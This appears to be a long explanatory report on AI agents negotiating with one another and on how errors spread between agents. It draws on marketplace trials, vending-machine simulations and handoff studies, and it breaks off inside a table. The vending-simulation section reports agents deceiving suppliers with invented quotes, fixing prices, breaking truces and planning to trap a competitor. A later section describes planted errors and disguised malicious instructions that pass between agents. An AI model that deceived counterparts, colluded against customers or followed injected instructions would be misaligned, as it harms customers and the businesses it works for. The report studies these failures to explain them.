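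People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These effects are additive in Anthropic's statistical model, so an item would sell for about $5.13 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus. That is a large difference given the median price of $12. In one case, a seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer in two markets, for $38 when a Haiku agent sold it and $65 when an Opus agent did.

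Anthropic says its results resemble those of Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), who also studied how a model's size affects its negotiating ability. But it warns that the deals did not occur at random, so the price estimates may overstate the Opus agents' bargaining skill if those agents were better at finding promising trades.

The participants with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 on average and that of Opus's deals at 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them ranked the Opus results higher, while 11 ranked the Haiku results higher. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if the model made no difference to the rankings. The survey is too small to establish that people can't tell the difference, but it suggests that a business shouldn't count on noticing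 when its agent is weaker.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set beforehand. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that the way people instruct their agents affects the results. Until there is more evidence, the bicycle maker shouldn't expect an instruction to bargain hard to make up for a weaker model.

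Some mistakes had nothing to do with price. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had correctly worked out what he liked, but not what he needed, and had no chance to ask. Another agent, while arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, claimed it had been busy moving into a new home. At least one agent kept to a small budget. An employee let it buy itself a gift for under $5, and it paid $3 for 19 ping-pong balls.

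The trial was friendlier than most markets, and nobody had much reason to cheat. The participants were volunteers who worked together, Anthropic supplied the money, and all the agents used models from one developer. Anthropic says that leaving people out of the deals does not reflect how it thinks companies should deploy agents.

### Agents competing for profit

Andon Labs' simulations put agents under much more pressure. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the basic version, in which one agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of which try to take advantage of it. Each model's score is averaged over five runs. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the agent starts with $500, exchanges between 3,000 and 6,000 messages per run, and is scored only on its final bank balance.

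Newer models are better at this. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ended with an average of just over $8,000. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in July. A model now seems able to keep a simulated shop profitable for a year, whereas Claudius could not keep its shop profitable for a month in 2025.

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. TechFeed reported the results of a round on 24 July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. The agents were told that their rivals were AI systems, but each used a human name that concealed which model it was.

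Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch passage about one price agreement. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15, and the others agreed. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose customers want 300 bottles and always choose the cheapest machine. If all three agents keep to $2.15, each sells 100 bottles at a profit of 65 cents per bottle, or $65 in total. If one agent drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 300 at a profit of 64 cents per bottle, or $192 in total. Sol's rivals had relied on a promise that Sol could profit from breaking. They also had little prospect of enforcing it in court, because agreements between competitors to fix prices are illegal in the United States.

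Andon Labs has looked for such behaviour in several Claude models, and the results do not improve steadily with each release. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that behaviour improved but performance declined. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published in June, describes the return of tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* covers the July tests.

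| Model, 2026 | Dealings with suppliers | Dealings with rival shops |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Deceptive negotiating | Formed a cartel that raised bottled water to $3 |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | No deception found | Joined price cartels, but less than earlier models |
| Fable 5 (June) | Claimed falsely that another distributor was quoting less | Was the only model to start price collusion, against Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 |
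| Opus 5 (July) | Invented competitors' quotes | Proposed or joined price agreements and broke 11 truces, against two for GPT and one for Kimi |

Worse conduct didn't always come with higher profits. Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less, but Fable 5 behaved worse, and Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a summary of news about the company, says it also underperformed. In other simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could control the competitor's prices.

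Opus 5 at one point recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but TechRepublic reports that the model later moved towards similar arrangements, such as dividing products between the shops. It also paid customers only $8.54 across six Arena runs, which the article calls a warning sign about refunds. Seymour Cash had made the opposite mistake and approved too many refunds. The models, instructions and customers all differed, so the contrast doesn't prove that newer models are more likely to put profit ahead of customers. A company should probably test its agent for both faults, since fixing one may cause the other.

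The Arena's setup also encourages hard bargaining. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on the testing of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes instructions that only the most profitable agents may continue after a year and that the others face shutdown. Few companies would give a purchasing agent such instructions. Because only the bank balance counts towards the score, an agent also loses nothing if its conduct harms its reputation after the simulated year ends. The results are better evidence of what an agent may do when given a badly chosen goal than of how often agents cheat in ordinary trade.

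Trials in real businesses avoid some of these problems. In *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) describes moving from the simulation to real cafés, stores and radio stations, and turning their operating histories into repeatable tests. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona, one of Andon Labs' agents, generated 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and lost money on a publicity event. The sales figure alone doesn't show whether the business made a profit.

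### What changes when both sides use agents

Claudius mostly lost money by being too accommodating to its human customers. People also stopped its worst deals. One employee knew about the onion law, another pointed out that Claudius couldn't hire anyone, and the trial's overseers removed the imposter chief executive. When Claudius and Cash talked only to each other, nobody interrupted, and they sometimes spent whole nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic changed their instructions.

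Two agents can therefore agree on something without either having checked it. The clearest example is Claudius and Cash, which ran on the same model, but the Arena agents ran on different models and still accepted Sol's promise. An agent can also make a false claim, just as a person can. If the bicycle maker's agent falsely told a tyre supplier's agent that a competitor was charging €2 less, the supplier's agent might lower its price to match. It could protect itself by asking for the competing offer in writing and confirming it with the competitor, if the competitor will answer, or by refusing to go below a price its company has set.

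Collusion is a risk that a single company's agent doesn't pose by itself. In the office shop, a bad price usually hurt the shop. When Arena agents agreed on a price floor, their customers paid more, and each shop's accounts would have looked healthier. A manager who reviews only the agent's profit has no reason to object. Somebody has to read the messages the agent exchanges with competitors to detect such an agreement, or block all contact with them to prevent one.

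The trials are weaker evidence about errors that spread between companies. Anthropic controlled every agent in Project Deal, and Andon Labs controlled the Arena, so both could read all sides of a negotiation, which real buyers and suppliers usually can't do. None of these trials followed a wrong quantity from one company's forecast into a supplier's production plan and then into the supplier's own orders.

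Anthropic discovered the difference between $38 and $65 for the same bicycle only because it ran the same market several times. The bicycle maker will see only the price its own agent negotiated for tyres. On every twentieth order, it could have a human buyer, or an agent using a different model, get a separate quote and compare the two.

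## How one agent's mistake becomes another agent's input

Suppose the bicycle maker's sales table records spring demand for 1,200 tyres in a column headed only "qty". Other tables in the same system count tyres in cartons of ten. The stock agent reads the 1,200 as cartons and tells the purchasing agent that the factory needs 12,000 tyres by 1 March. Even if every later agent does its job correctly, the company will order ten times too many tyres.

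The stock agent had to guess the unit, but its message contains only the resulting number, with no sign that it was a guess. The purchasing agent doesn't check the number because its task is to buy the quantity it receives, and it may have no access to the sales table. Narrow permissions reduce the damage an agent can do, but they also make it harder for the agent to check the information it receives.

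The purchasing agent then asks a supplier to quote for 12,000 tyres. Its message leaves out where the number came from and what the tyres are for. If it mentioned 600 bicycles, the supplier's sales agent could calculate that the order comes to 20 tyres per bicycle, but the bicycle maker may not want suppliers to know its production plans. The sales agent checks what matters to its own principal, such as spare capacity and whether the customer pays its bills, and a big order is good for the supplier. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between agents with separate principals, points out that the same act can be faithful to one principal and a failure for another.

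The sales agent reserves factory time, and the supplier's planning agent orders rubber to match. The planning agent doesn't check whether the customer has placed an order, because a reservation looks the same in the schedule whether it comes from a firm order or an enquiry. The two companies' records now agree, so anyone who compares them will find nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

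A simpler case occurred in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers work towards shared goals. The agents worked with a contact list of 93 people that one of them had invented. Asking to see the list would have exposed the error. The case shows that an error can spread even when there is no original data for an agent to misread, though a single anecdote can't establish how often this happens.

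### What a summary leaves out

A handoff can damage information even when the sending agent has understood it correctly. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated office tasks, such as sending a document outside the company without the required security approval. In each of 1,296 runs, a reviewing agent correctly spotted the obstacle. A second step turned its finding into a summary, plan or note. A third agent, which couldn't see the full policy, then chose an action.

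The third agent never chose a forbidden action when the finding reached it unaltered. After a simulated series of summaries, 97.2% of the handoffs no longer treated the missing approval as something to resolve before acting, and the third agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of runs. Other handoffs left the approval for someone later in the chain to resolve. These played down the missing approval less often, in 76.7% of runs, but led to forbidden actions in 60.8%. The handoffs often still mentioned the missing approval, but called it a formality or something to look at later.

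A company would probably see lower rates, because the tasks were artificial and the researchers chose kinds of handoff that they expected to weaken a requirement. They also told the third agent that a caveat alone was no reason to stop. Still, the bicycle maker could easily lose a warning in the same way. If the stock agent wrote "do not order until sales confirms the unit", a summary might shorten this to "unit to be confirmed", and the purchasing agent might order anyway.

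The best-known catalogue of failures between agents is Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they examined more than 1,600 recorded runs in seven frameworks, which are software kits for building systems of agents, and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that poor specification of the task or the agents' roles accounted for 42% of failures, breakdowns between agents for 37%, and inadequate checking for 21%, though these figures seem to come from an earlier version with just over 200 runs. According to *LumiMAS* (2025), the breakdowns between agents include withholding information that another agent needs and ignoring another agent's contributions.

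Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove these failures, because many of them come from how people organize the system. Their catalogue covers agents that share a process and a workspace, so it fits the bicycle maker's own two agents better than the supplier's. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* finds that a few of these failures, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own records. Other failures appear only when the agents have separate principals or private information.

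### A simple model of spreading

How far an error spreads depends on how many agents use each output and how often they accept the errors in it. Suppose each output feeds *k* agents, and each of them passes an error on with probability *q*. One faulty output then leads, on average, to *R* = *kq* more faulty outputs. This spreading number, *R*, works like the reproduction number of an infectious disease.

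An error that starts with one agent reaches an average of 1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … agents. If *R* is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − *R*). With *k* = 4 and *q* = 0.2, *R* is 0.8 and the error reaches about five agents, counting the first. With *q* = 0.3, *R* is 1.2 and the sum grows without limit. After ten rounds of handoffs, the error would have reached about 32 agents on average.

Individual outcomes vary widely around these averages. Even with *q* = 0.3, there is a 24% chance that none of the first four agents passes the error on (0.7⁴), and a chance of about 60% that the error eventually dies out. The average still grows because the remaining errors spread so widely. A company that has seen several errors die out therefore can't conclude that its *R* is below 1.

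The model assumes that *k* and *q* are the same for every agent, that each agent accepts or rejects the error independently, and that no agent receives it twice. It also assumes that an agent never drops an error it has accepted, and that there are always more agents to reach. Real systems break all of these assumptions. For example, agents that share a model or data tend to make the same errors, and a company with eight agents can't have 32 agents in error.

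*R* also counts agents, not money. In the tyre purchase, each output goes mainly to one other agent, so *k* is about 1 and *R* can't be much higher. Yet one error that reaches the last agent is enough to cause an order for 12,000 tyres. If each of three handoffs passes the error on with a probability of 0.9, it reaches the last agent 73% of the time.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller model that allows for repeated exposure and recovery. In each round, an agent that has accepted an error drops it with probability δ. An agent that hasn't accepted the error has a probability β of accepting it from each agent it reads that holds it. A matrix *A* records which agents read which. An error held by a few agents spreads at first if βρ(*A*) > δ, where ρ(*A*), the spectral radius of the matrix, measures how strongly the network feeds its outputs back into itself. If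 every agent reads *k* others and always drops an error after one round (δ = 1), the condition becomes β*k* > 1, which is the same as *R* > 1.

The condition can mislead when agents form a one-way chain. No output returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(*A*) is zero and the formula predicts no growth, but an error can still reach the last agent. Xie and colleagues call the indicator they derive from the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

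### Experiments in which errors spread

Xie and colleagues measured the spread of errors directly by planting one in six widely used frameworks. They put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did, including in systems where some agents were assigned to review the others' work.

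In two frameworks where a coordinator directs several workers, an error planted in the coordinator reached every agent. An error planted in a worker had to get past the coordinator first, so it reached only 15.9% of agents in one framework and 9.7% in the other.

Plainly worded false claims, inserted from outside as ordinary messages, corrupted the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in almost every setting, although the figure was 46.7% in one. Claims disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix usually got through, so malicious instructions can also spread between agents. How an error arrives seems to matter a great deal. The stock agent's forecast is more like the disguised claims than an ordinary message, because the purchasing agent's job is to buy whatever the forecast calls for.

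Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared an error that one agent receives with an error that all of them receive. They tested three Qwen models and six ways of connecting the agents on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. A factual error given to one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while an error in the agents' shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points. In one system where the agents were connected in a mesh, accuracy fell from 38% to 8%.

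The difference suggests that agents with correct information can often outweigh one that has been misled. If other agents at the bicycle maker also read the sales table, a wrong figure in it would therefore be more dangerous than one agent's misreading, but in the tyre example no other agent reads it.

Yu and colleagues also built a model called REPA, which replaces the single probability *q* with separate measurements for each agent. They ran the agents with ordinary and altered inputs and scored how much each agent's input and output changed, using four kinds of error. They used these scores to fit a matrix for each agent that converts a change in its input into a change in its output. REPA predicts the effect on the final answer by multiplying the matrices along each path through the system and adding the products. This is the matrix counterpart of the sum 1 + *R* + *R*² + …, but it has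 finitely many terms because each run has a finite number of steps.

REPA was good at predicting which set-ups would be affected most. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, against 0.47 for a regression that went straight from the initial error to the final answer. It was much worse at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. A company could use such a model to decide which agent's output to check first, but not to estimate how large an error's effect would be.

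Discussion between agents can also remove a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system whose agents estimated probabilities. In one case, agents criticized each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, the later agents in a chain settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The stock agent's guess about cartons turns into a firm requirement in the same way.

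### Experiments in which later agents corrected errors

Other researchers found that agents corrected or weakened earlier claims more often than they amplified them. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the earlier answers and wrote its own version. In the three-agent chains, a score for false or unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. The researchers also traced individual claims from one agent to the next. The later agent corrected or weakened 54.6% of them and amplified 7.3%.

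Some of this improvement came from later agents saying less. They deleted or wrongly "corrected" 15.2% of the claims, and the factual accuracy of the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769. The order of the models may explain much of the rest. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA-3-70B always went third, so the improvement at the end of the chain may reflect the change of model rather than the benefit of a third review.

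The topics also made correction easier, because a model that has learned about photosynthesis can recognize a false statement about it without help. But no model has learned how many tyres this bicycle maker needs in spring, so the purchasing agent can correct the forecast only if it can see the sales table or the production plan.

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how often agents corrected wrong answers and how often they made right answers wrong. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked on it and a critic reviewed the result. The study tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in these roles. Claude was the best at correcting errors. As executor, it turned a wrong answer into a right one in 10.0% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 0.25%.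 Critics corrected wrong answers in 2.7% to 5.2% of cases and made right answers wrong in 0.25% to 1.9%, depending on the model.

Every model in a later role therefore corrected more errors than it introduced, but the later agents couldn't make up for a poor start. The planner's error rate was the strongest predictor of failure. On one set of exam questions, that rate ranged from 7% for Gemini to 40% for GPT-4o. The bicycle maker would probably gain more from a better stock agent than from adding another agent to review the purchase order.

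Whether anyone catches an error also depends on who can compare the agents' work. Kim and colleagues compared several arrangements in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). In some, a coordinator cross-checked the agents' reasoning before combining it, and in others the agents challenged one another. Both methods caught errors, but agents that worked independently, with nobody comparing their reasoning, showed no correction. A hybrid arrangement, which used more messages than the coordinator arrangement, raised the overhead from 285% to 515% without a statistically significant further benefit.

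*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites error-amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a coordinator, and models why a coordinator helps. The model uses the same calculation as for errors over a long task, with agents in place of steps. If five agents each get their part of a job wrong 5% of the time, the job fails 23% of the time without checks, but only 4.9% of the time if a coordinator catches four errors in five. In this model, five agents can't raise the failure rate more than fivefold. A factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents or a different definition, so the finding that a coordinator reduces error amplification is safer to rely on than the number.

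A coordinator is also a weak point. In Xie and colleagues' tests, an error planted in the coordinator reached every agent. If the bicycle maker used a coordinator, it should check the coordinator's output before any other agent's.

### Structured handoffs, source labels and the original task

A structured handoff replaces a free summary with fixed fields that every sender must fill in. Some fields can be source labels, which record where a claim came from and whether anybody has confirmed it. For the tyre forecast, the fields might look like this.

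| Field | What the stock agent enters | What the purchasing agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | 12,000 single tyres | Compare it with earlier orders |
| Source | Sales table, column "qty", value 1,200 | Notice that the two numbers differ |
| Assumption | The column counts cartons of ten | Ask the sales department |
| Purpose | Tyres for 600 bicycles | Work out that this means 20 tyres per bicycle |
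| Status | Do not order until sales confirms the unit | Hold the order |

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of such fields. They took 64 handoffs, most of which no longer conveyed that the original obstacle was binding, and added four facts: that the agent must stop, what has to happen first, who can resolve the matter, and what the agent may do in the meantime. The share of runs in which the next agent recognized the obstacle rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero.

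The instruction to stop mattered most. When the researchers left it out but included the other three facts, 7.0% of runs still ended in a forbidden action. No runs did when they left out any one of the other facts instead. In a related test, stating only what had to happen before the action left the rate of forbidden actions at 73.4%. Marking a unit as "unconfirmed" may therefore do little to prevent an order unless another field contains the instruction "do not order".

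The researchers also prevented most forbidden actions by telling the last agent to check for authorization before acting. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, but the handoff remained defective and could still mislead any other agent that used it.

In these tests, the researchers filled in each field correctly. A real stock agent has to fill in the fields itself, and it may not notice that it has assumed a unit. The source field is more robust because the agent can copy the column name and value even if it doesn't recognize that anything is doubtful.

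Barrak reports the largest gain in accuracy from structured handoffs. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on programming questions rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. Most of that gain probably came from a change in how the first agent received the question or gave its answer, rather than from the handoffs. As planner in the structured version, Claude got about 96% of these questions right before any handoff, compared with 54% when it answered alone in the ordinary way. Across all combinations of models and question sets, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 36.2, and on the logic questions it never exceeded 4 points. The structured version also cost two to three times as much as a single model and took considerably longer.

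Xie and colleagues built a more elaborate system of source labels. Their software sits between the agents, splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It forwards claims that follow from the confirmed ones and returns contradictory ones to the sender with the conflicting evidence. Depending on the setting, it checks the remaining claims against outside evidence or forwards them marked as uncertain.

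With this system, the final result was free of the planted error in 89% to 94% of runs on average, compared with 32% when the agents merely reviewed their own messages before sending them. The system had to be able to withhold claims to achieve this. When it could only label them, just 3.1% of runs escaped the error, compared with 2.2% with no protection at all. The strictest setting used more than four times as much text processing per usable result as self-review and took more than twice as long. That would hardly be worthwhile for a €50 order of inner tubes, but a delay of a few minutes doesn't matter when ordering 12,000 tyres.

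An agent has to go back to the original task to check whether a number still serves its purpose, because a label records only where the number came from. Yu and colleagues tried a version of this by using the original question to search for evidence, which they gave to one agent that REPA had selected. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than without the search, and the system processed 16% more text. The test included no planted errors, so it shows that fresh evidence improves answers generally, but not that it repairs an error already passing between agents. In Jamshidi and colleagues' comparison, a method that gave the model relevant documents was also more factually accurate than the chain of agents (0.798 against 0.769).

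The original task at the bicycle maker is to fit tyres to 600 bicycles. A fixed rule outside the model could divide the number of tyres ordered by the number of bicycles and hold any order above, say, two and a half tyres per bicycle. This wouldn't need a better model or a search for evidence, but somebody would have to make sure that the request includes the number of bicycles and that this number doesn't come from the same misread table.

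The best place for this check is between the stock agent and the purchasing agent, before any supplier has reserved capacity. The supplier's sales agent can't apply the rule because it doesn't have the number of bicycles the tyres are for. But it can detect that this customer has never ordered more than 1,500 tyres at a time and ask a person at the bicycle maker whether 12,000 is right.

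## Shared models and shared data: why many agents can fail at once

Agents can also make the same error without exchanging messages. Suppose a database of tyre suppliers wrongly lists one supplier as closed. The bicycle maker's purchasing agent reads the entry and orders elsewhere, and so do the agents of forty other companies that subscribe to the database. The same can happen when many agents read one price feed, run on the same model that misreads a certain kind of invoice, or follow instructions that a software vendor put into all its products. Errors that agents tend to make together for such reasons are called correlated errors. The consultancy BCG warns that independent agents may settle on one harmful strategy if they all rely on the same faulty data.

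A company has to handle a shared fault differently from an error that passes along a chain. If the purchasing agent acts on the stock agent's misreading, pausing the handoff between them stops the error. If forty agents read the same wrong database entry, cutting off contact between them doesn't help, and somebody has to correct the entry. A shared fault can also affect every agent within minutes, and if they all buy at once, they may move prices.

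The two kinds of failure often combine, because a shared fault weakens the checks along a chain. Suppose three agents check a wrong tyre count, and each accepts it half the time. If they judge independently, all three accept it 12.5% of the time (0.5³). If they check it against the same faulty table and always reach the same verdict, all three accept it 50% of the time.

A chain can also make one source look like several. The stock agent's forecast of 12,000 might go into a planning document and from there into a sales summary. The purchasing agent then finds the same number in three places and treats it as confirmed. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that it is in general impossible to tell from the content of reports whether they come from separate evidence or repeat the same evidence. Bara also had a language model write many reports on the same document and combined them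 as if they were independent. The estimated range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% of the time with 32, because the repeated reports made the range narrower without making it more accurate. A program for removing duplicates reacted to similar wording but hardly at all to whether reports shared a source. An agent therefore needs source labels to know whether matching reports are independent.

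### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two agents review an order that the bicycle maker should reject, and either of them can stop it. Each wrongly approves it with probability *p*. The correlation between their errors is *r*, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The probability that both approve the bad order is

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the probability that two independent checkers both err, and the second is the increase due to correlated errors. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If an error counts as 1 and a correct verdict as 0, each checker's result has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The correlation *r* is the amount by which the joint error rate exceeds *p*², divided by this variance.

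| Correlation *r* | Both miss the error, if each misses 10% | Both miss the error, if each misses 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 2.0% |

If one checker misses 10% of bad orders, adding a second with the same error rate cuts the share that gets through to 1% if their errors are independent, but only to 6.4% if the correlation between their errors (*r*) is 0.6. Two strongly correlated checkers that each miss 2% do almost as well as two independent ones that each miss 10%, so a company may gain as much from a more accurate checker as from a more independent one.

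Measurements suggest that a correlation of 0.6 is realistic for leading models, at least in some tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers to a prompt was better. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 on 400 general pairs and 0.60 on 300 pairs about safety. On the general set, when one model erred, another also erred 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

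Ten checkers built from five smaller models had a correlation of only 0.18 on the general set, but they were right 63% of the time, against 92% for the three leading models. Based on the formula and these averages, two of the weaker checkers would both err on about 18% of pairs despite their low correlation, compared with about 5% for two of the leading models.

Adding more checkers helps only up to a limit if their judgments are correlated. With an average correlation of *r*, *n* checkers provide as much statistical information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/*r*. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best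 single model 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the majority by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

None of these tests involved purchase orders, and Hossain and colleagues caution against applying their estimates to different tasks. The bicycle maker could estimate its own *r* by planting mistakes in old orders and having both agents review them. It would need several hundred bad orders for a reliable figure, because if each agent misses 10%, 100 bad orders would produce only about ten misses per agent.

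### When two models give the same wrong answer

A company can also have two agents calculate a number separately and hold the order if their results differ. This protects the company even when both agents are wrong, as long as their answers differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using answers from more than 350 models. In one test, 71 of the models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, whose questions usually had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

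The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it differs from the formula's *r*, which depends on how often they are wrong together. Two models could err independently and still always give the same wrong answer, if every question had one wrong option that was much more tempting than the others. A company that compares two agents' numbers to catch errors needs both figures. If two agents are both wrong on the same 6.4% of orders and their numbers match in 60% of those cases, the comparison misses an error on about 3.8% of orders. This is only an illustration, since the two figures come from different tests.

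Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. Agents bought from two vendors may therefore still make the same errors.

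These models are now old, but newer results suggest the same thing. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, lower than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting didn't reveal which one.

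Shared errors may be an even bigger problem in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of this correlation may come from events that surprise every forecaster. The figure also concerns the size of numerical errors, so it doesn't fit the formula for yes-or-no checks. Even so, the bicycle maker has little reason to trust a spring forecast just because three models agree on it.

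### Agents that follow the majority

The models discussed so far answered separately. Agents that see one another's answers may also give up a correct answer because the others disagree, which makes their errors correlated even if their models and data differ.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 models on nine tasks by showing each model responses from seven supposed peers that all gave the same wrong answer. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. Asking them to reason first halved this to 6.7%.

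Even meaningless labels made a large difference. The rate rose from 13.3% to 16.4% when the model and its peers all belonged to "Group Blue", and fell to 4.2% when the peers belonged to "Group Green". One peer giving the correct answer did not reliably help. When the majority shared the model's group and the correct peer came from the other group, the models followed the majority in 21.4% of trials, averaged over three kinds of group. A company that adds one dissenting agent to a team therefore can't assume the others will follow it.

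The earlier *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found much stronger conformity in one older model, Llama3-70B. The model followed a wrong majority of six in 69.9% of cases and a majority of three in 32.6%. The agents in that test had also gone through earlier rounds of discussion, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 13.3%.

Discussion can overturn a correct majority. In an example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents discussed whether spiders approach people. They began four to three in favour of the right answer, with confidence between 55% and 63%. Over three rounds, they repeated a plausible but weak explanation and settled on the wrong answer, with two of them reporting 72% and 80% confidence. The agents therefore showed more agreement and more confidence in the last round than at the start, even though their answer was wrong.

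### Two datasets and one supplier's stock

Using several databases instead of one makes a shared error less likely, but the databases may disagree for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

Suppose the bicycle maker needs 1,200 tyres. A marketplace database lists 1,400 in stock at one supplier, while the supplier's own data feed lists 500. The marketplace copies the supplier's warehouse count every night. Since last night, the supplier has shipped 100 tyres, and it has promised 800 of the remaining 1,300 to other customers. Its own feed counts only tyres that are still for sale. The marketplace figure is higher because it is out of date by 100 tyres and counts the 800 promised tyres as in stock.

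With the marketplace database alone, the purchasing agent would have ordered 1,200 tyres and perhaps learned a week later that 700 were missing. The second dataset exposes the problem, but the agent still needs a way to resolve it, and the simplest rules work badly:

- The average, 950, is not a count of anything.
- The most recent figure happens to be the right one here. If the marketplace updated its copy a minute later, the most recent figure would be 1,300 and would still include the promised tyres.
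- A majority vote fails if a third database copies the marketplace, since 1,400 then wins by two to one.
- The lowest figure protects against a shortage, but it would make the agent reject a supplier whose new delivery hasn't yet reached one of the datasets.

The agent would do better to hold the order and ask the supplier how many tyres it can promise for 1 March. The answer might be 1,200 if the supplier's factory can make 700 more by then, but neither dataset contains that information. To ask a useful question, the agent needs to know what each figure counts, when somebody last updated it and where it came from.

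Responsibility for a failed order is harder to assign, because everyone involved can reasonably say that their own part worked. The marketplace copied the warehouse count correctly, the supplier's feed is accurate, and an employee of the bicycle maker may have connected both to a field called "stock" years ago. The bicycle maker could decide in advance which source to rely on for each kind of question and name an employee to settle conflicts. This work grows quickly as datasets are added, because five datasets form ten pairs that can conflict, compared with one pair for two datasets.

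### Mixed models, independent data and blind first answers

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, tested mixed models and independent data separately. Small models proposed actions in simulated data systems, such as restarting a job or changing a database's structure. Two checkers had to approve each action, and the researchers varied only the second. The table gives the share of 849 unsafe proposals that both checkers approved.

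| Second checker | Reads the same underlying data | Reads an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
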